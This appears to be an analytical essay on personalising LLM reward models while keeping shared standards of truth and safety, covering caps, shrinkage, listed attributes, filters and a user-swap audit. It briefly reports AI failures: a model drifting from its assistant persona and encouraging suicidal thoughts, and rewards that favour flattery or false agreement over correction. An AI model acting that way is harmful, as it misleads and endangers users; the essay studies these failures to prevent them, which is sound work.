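Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled choices serves an average user who may not exist. The people most at risk of being poorly served are those whose tastes differ from the majority's on several qualities at once, such as formality, detail and tone. Suppose 60% of users share the majority taste on each of these three qualities, and tastes on the three are independent. Then only 22% of users agree with the majority on all three, so a policy that always follows the majority gets at least one quality wrong for the other 78%, and all three wrong for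 6% of users.

Gârbacea also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from voting theory that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, which fit scores, so Gârbacea uses it only to motivate the claim that no way of pooling preferences is neutral.

The paper calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that the minority gain and the majority lose nothing. This is plausible for tone and length. The claim can be wrong for accuracy, because a pooled reward lets novices who can't tell right answers from wrong ones benefit from experts' choices. The paper's evidence for large gains is also weak. It cites improvements of 15% to 30% on LaMP, whose writing tasks test how well a model imitates a person's own texts. Gains in predicting real people's choices between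 responses have usually been one to five points.

Critics object that nobody can hold models to a shared standard if everyone gets a different one. Gârbacea replies that a model can personalise within limits, and sorts behaviour into three groups.

| Behaviour | Gârbacea's rule |
|---|---|
| Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise | Personalise |
| Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable users | Personalise with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has learned |
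| Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others | Keep the same for everyone, whatever the user prefers |

Gârbacea's reason is that style mainly affects the user, while inaccurate or unsafe content affects others. This doesn't quite explain why facts should stay fixed, since a false answer about running a generator in a garage mainly endangers the person who asked. A better reason is that this person wanted to know whether it was safe, and would reject the false answer if they learned the truth.

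In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk and colleagues also accept personalisation within limits, but focus on who sets them. In their first tier, the company that provides the model must block output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content and threats of violence. In the second tier, that company, or one that builds an application on the model, can add rules that forbid some output, such as hate speech, or require some, such as several viewpoints on a contentious topic. In the third tier, users choose freely among whatever the other tiers allow, so a user could have a sarcastic chatbot but not a racist one.

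Gârbacea's proposal would keep the same standard of truthfulness for everyone. The tiered proposal would do so only if the provider required it, because a false answer is seldom illegal.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep fixed

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains which rules can be changed in the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, which mostly forbid things such as contributing to catastrophic risks or physical harm. Defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity change only in response to explicit instructions, while tone and style can also adapt to implicit cues. OpenAI wants users to have to ask for a different factual stance so that the change stays visible.

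In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two versions and found the ranking essentially unchanged. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new version drops most detailed rules about style and leaves style more to users' preferences. It also adds guidance on memory. A preference that the model infers from context never overrides an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank.

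The Spec covers how models behave, but we can apply the same distinction to a personalised reward. A user's choices between responses are implicit evidence of what they want, so those choices could change the reward for brevity or warmth but not for truthfulness, however often the user picked false answers. A user who wanted a debating partner to defend a false claim could still ask for one explicitly.

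The line between style and standards is disputed, and OpenAI has moved it. In the October version, it changed the requirement to control an action's side effects from a hard rule to a default, though this may make little practical difference. It also cut back guidance on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity. OpenAI described this as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that these qualities are more than style.

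According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets out desired character traits, values and guidelines for behaviour, and explains the reasons for them. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Both documents leave room for judgement, but the Spec relies more on ranking instructions, while the constitution relies more on traits the model should have in every conversation.

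One way to build in such traits is character training, which trains a stable personality into the model's weights. Lambert reports that this is more robust than describing the personality in a prompt. In one example, researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different personalities and asked each where to buy steroids. Every version refused, each in its own manner. One question isn't enough to show that standards generally stay the same when the personality changes, and Lambert notes that the same training can instil any trait, good or bad.

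Models don't always meet written standards. In tests that OpenAI published before the October rewrite, GPT-4o followed the Spec in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These figures cover the whole Spec, including style, so they don't show how well models meet the fixed standards across users.

### Who chooses the common standards

Somebody has to decide what counts as accurate, safe or objective. A company that decides this for every user may impose its own views, which is one of the things personalisation was meant to prevent.

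One reply is that pooled training already imposes some people's views, but less openly. Kirk and colleagues cite one project in which five contractors supplied half the data, and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80%. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Developers also write the instructions defining a good response for these workers. Removing the published standards would leave these unpublished ones in place. This is a good argument for stating the standards openly, but it doesn't show that a company has the right to choose them.

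Gârbacea focuses instead on the procedure for choosing shared standards. Societies whose members hold different values still agree on laws, through public deliberation and ways to challenge the result. OpenAI's process for writing its Model Spec has some of these features. The company publishes the Spec, collects criticism and says that many changes came from public feedback. But staff from across the company approve the final text, and outsiders have no vote.

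Dividing the decision, as Kirk and colleagues propose, keeps any one company from settling everything. But laws differ between countries, and a government that outlaws criticism of itself would put that criticism in the first tier. The provider of a widely used model also still has a great deal of power, because its limits bind every application built on that model.

A short list of common standards reduces the problem. Few people want a chatbot to give different safe doses to people with the same medical needs, but many would object to one fixed answer on whether abortion is wrong. The remaining difficulty is technical, because the reward has to vary between users without changing the standards on the list.

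### Capping the per-user term

Write the reward as a population term c and a per-user term d:

r(x, y, u) = c(x, y) + d(x, y, u)

A cap limits d to values between −κ and κ. Suppose a user who hates being contradicted asks a question whose true answer contradicts them. Setting κ = 1 changes which answer gets the higher reward.

| | Common score | User's departure | Total without a cap | Total with a cap of 1 |
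|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 2 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| False answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cap changes the result from a win by 1 for the false answer to a win by 1 for the true answer. If the user also added 3 to the false answer, the cap would reduce this to 1 and the two would tie. With a cap of κ on each response's score, the gap between two responses can therefore still shift by up to 2κ, so only a common gap larger than that is completely safe.

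The true answer's smaller margin under the cap also matters if the reward is used to train a policy. Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often and the penalty weight β is 0.5. With the common score alone, the trained policy gives the true answer 98% of the time. In the table's example, it gives the true answer 88% of the time with the cap and 12% without it. Best-of-N selection under the cap would pick the true answer every time if it was among the candidates.

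The main weakness of a cap is that it protects common gaps by size, regardless of whether they concern truth or taste. If most people strongly prefer long answers, so that the common gap is 3, a cap of 1 leaves the long answer ahead even for someone who strongly prefers short ones. But a subtle error that most people miss may have a common gap of only 0.5, which a cap of 1 doesn't protect. If most users share a misconception, the population term may itself favour the false answer. A developer who wants the cap to protect accuracy needs a common score that depends on accuracy, for instance one based on experts' checks.

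P-RLHF, PReF, LoRe and RBD don't include such a cap, so we can't tell from their results how much it would reduce accuracy. There is evidence for a different kind of cap, on a policy's internal activations. Lambert describes how Lu and colleagues found a direction in these activations that separates a model's usual assistant persona from characters such as tricksters and bards. In a long conversation with a simulated user in distress, the model drifted away from the assistant persona and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

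Let p be how far the activations lie along this direction, and τ the lowest value allowed. The cap acts only when p falls below τ, adding τ − p in that direction to bring p back up to τ. This reduced harmful responses with little loss of ability. But the cap needed only one known direction and applied it identically to everyone, whereas a per-user reward could favour falsehoods in many different ways.

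### Shrinking the per-user term when data are few

A cap is equally strict with a user who has made five choices and one who has made 500. Shrinkage instead pulls the per-user term towards zero when there is little evidence for it. Suppose each of a user's n choices gives a noisy measurement of their departure from the common score, and the average measurement is m. Choosing the d that minimises

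n(d − m)² + k·d²

gives d = m · n / (n + k), where k sets the strength of the shrinkage. Take the same user, who subtracts 3 from the true answer, and let k = 15.

| Past choices | Estimated departure | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.75 | True answer, by 1.25 |
| 15 | −1.50 | True answer, by 0.50 |
| 30 | −2.00 | Tie |
| 200 | −2.79 | False answer, by 0.79 |

Shrinkage helps avoid mistaking noise in a user's choices for taste. But if a user really does prefer responses that agree with them, shrinkage does less to keep that preference out of the reward as the user makes more choices. It also gives new users nearly the same reward as everyone else, even the new users with the most unusual tastes.

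Eldagla and colleagues tested a version of this. RBD averages its loss over all pairs but its penalty over users, so the penalty's strength relative to a user's own data is inversely proportional to that user's number of pairs. A user with a tenth of the average number gets a penalty ten times as strong as a user with the average number. The per-user terms still brought no benefit on real people's choices.

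The same experiments show that a penalty doesn't guarantee a common standard. When RBD used only one reward function, 13 of 1,000 fitted users got a negative total weight, so the model reversed every one of the population's preferences for them. This was too rare to affect average accuracy, but if the shared function had measured factual accuracy, the model would have rewarded errors for those 13 users.

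### Personalising only listed attributes

A developer can also name the qualities that may vary and leave everything else in the common score:

r(x, y, u) = c(x, y) + w_u1 · a₁(x, y) + … + w_uK · a_K(x, y)

Here a₁ to a_K are measures that the developer chose, such as length, formality and use of examples. If none of them measures agreement, the user who hates contradiction cannot directly penalise it.

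A short list of attributes also helps when there is little data per person. In the earlier example, about 72 irrelevant traits out of 4,096 candidates fitted a user's 15 choices by luck. With ten listed attributes, the expected number of irrelevant ones that fit by luck is about 0.16.

Attributes that look harmless can still affect standards. Most lists of attributes that users may personalise would include warmth, but in the example of the faulty proof, a user's weight of 1.5 on warmth made praise beat a correction by 3 to 2. An equally warm correction would have scored 5. The developer therefore also needs a policy that can produce warm corrections, and a limit on the weight for cases where it produces none. Brevity carries a similar risk. Cahyono found that a remembered preference for short answers led models to omit critical warnings.

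Researchers have tested ways to control specific traits in the policy itself. Lambert describes persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. To find one, researchers average the activations for responses that show the trait, then subtract the average activations for responses that suppress it. Adding more or less of this vector strengthens or weakens the trait. Feng and colleagues built ten vectors, one for each end of five personality dimensions, and found that they could combine traits by adding the vectors. One set of weights could then serve many users, with ten numbers per user to set how much of each vector to add.

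These vectors pointed in nearly unrelated directions for different personality dimensions, but this doesn't show that adding warmth leaves factual accuracy unchanged. The attributes are also hard to measure, as Eldagla and colleagues found with concepts such as repetition. A list of attributes excludes any taste the developer didn't think of, such as a liking for dry humour.

### Applying hard constraints before the reward

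A system can remove unacceptable responses before the per-user reward scores them, instead of adjusting the scores. It generates several candidates, applies the same check for every user, and picks the passing response with the highest per-user reward. In the example, the check removes the false answer. If a blunt true answer and a tactful one remain, the system can choose between them using the per-user reward without a cap. During training, the developer can give every response that fails the check the same very low reward.

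Checking candidate answers before a personalised reward model chooses among them protects the common standard only if the check is reliable. If a system generates 30 candidates, half of them false, and the check independently misses each false one 5% of the time, at least one false answer gets through 54% of the time. This hardly matters for a user whose reward favours truth, because a true answer will usually score highest. But if a user's reward favours false answers, the system will pick one whenever one gets through.

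The filter that Williams and colleagues tried had a similar weakness, since the policy could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed it. They filtered training data, so their result is only indirect evidence about filtering candidate responses for a user.

A hard constraint also rules out useful compromises. A child may need a slightly inaccurate explanation to understand something, but a strict accuracy check could reject it. If every candidate response fails the constraint, the system needs a fallback. Kirk and colleagues suggest that requests that break the law should mostly get a refusal, while those that break a provider's own rules might get a warning, an explanation or an offer of support.

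### Limiting profiles to the tasks they came from

Some of the worst failures come from applying a preference in a context where the user never expressed it. KIberblick reports that under the October Model Spec, a request made in one context shouldn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so. The Spec also limits where the model may share private information. In its example, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues.

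The equivalent for a reward model is a separate set of weights for each task. For the user who spent a month choosing warm replies about a bereavement, the weight on warmth might rise to 1.5 for condolences but stay at 0.5 for mathematics. Praise for the faulty proof would then score 1, and the correction would score 2.

Learning separate weights for each task worsens the shortage of data. Fifteen choices spread evenly over five tasks leave three for each. A developer could shrink each task's weights towards the user's overall weights, but then the user's preference about bereavement would again have some effect on mathematics. The system also has to recognise the task, and users have to repeat preferences that they hold for every task.

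The evidence for this design is indirect, because neither of the experiments described here tested a reward model with separate weights for each task. The models tested on *PairPref* usually applied a preference in situations it didn't suit, so a developer can't rely on them to limit where a preference applies. In Rezk and colleagues' title-writing test, a prompt with only the most relevant past examples did slightly better than one with past examples in general, so narrowing the record doesn't necessarily make answers worse.

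Task limits also don't help when a preference is harmful within its own task. If someone always rejects corrections of their proofs, their mathematics profile will come to favour praise.

### Swapping users on questions with fixed answers

All these designs can fail without anyone noticing, so a developer needs to check them, for example by keeping the question the same and swapping the user representation. If the substance of the answer changes, the design has failed, unlike in the shuffled-user tests, where a difference between users was a sign of successful personalisation.

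The audit starts with questions whose answers should not depend on the user, such as whether a petrol generator is safe in a garage or whether a proof is valid. Each question needs a correct response and an incorrect one, matched in length and tone. The developer scores both with the reward model conditioned on each of many users' representations, and records how often the incorrect one scores higher. The developer then has the policy answer each question for each user and compares the verdicts, ignoring differences in style.

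The first stage takes little compute. With 1,000 users and 200 questions, it requires 400,000 scores, which takes about 15 minutes on one GPU at the 2.3 milliseconds per score that Zhang and He measured for short texts. Writing 200,000 answers would take about 83 hours at the speed they measured for headlines, and longer for full explanations.

The results need to include each user's failure rate, because an average can hide a small group for whom the incorrect response always wins. A small audit may miss such a group. If the group makes up 2% of users, a random sample of 20 users has a 67% chance of including none of them, and a sample of about 150 reduces that chance to 5%.

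The policy stage also needs a control, because a policy can answer the same user differently on different runs. If repeating a question for one user changes the verdict 5% of the time and swapping users changes it 7% of the time, most of the variation is unrelated to the user.

Developers can also compare personalised answers with answers that use no personal information. Under the October Spec, according to KIberblick, users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. In P-RLHF, the generic embedding trained for unknown users would provide this baseline. Other systems could use an empty profile.

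Researchers have run tests much like this one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues swapped biographies and Bhattacharjee and colleagues swapped profiles, but both tested policies rather than personalised reward models. Dong and colleagues measured the personalisation tax in reward models, but they compared each fine-tuned model with the original instead of comparing the same question across users' representations.

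Passing the audit doesn't prove that the answers are good. A model that gives everyone the same false answer passes the comparison between users, so the questions need known answers. A model that has learned nothing about its users passes too. The audit can also miss a policy that works out who the user is from the conversation, as policies did in experiments by Williams and colleagues, unless the developer also swaps the conversation history.

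Choosing the audit questions reopens the dispute over common standards. "Is it safe to run this in my garage?" has one answer for a petrol generator and another for a battery power station, so the audit must specify such facts in the question. For questions such as whether abortion is wrong, the developer first has to decide whether an answer that varies with the user is a failure.
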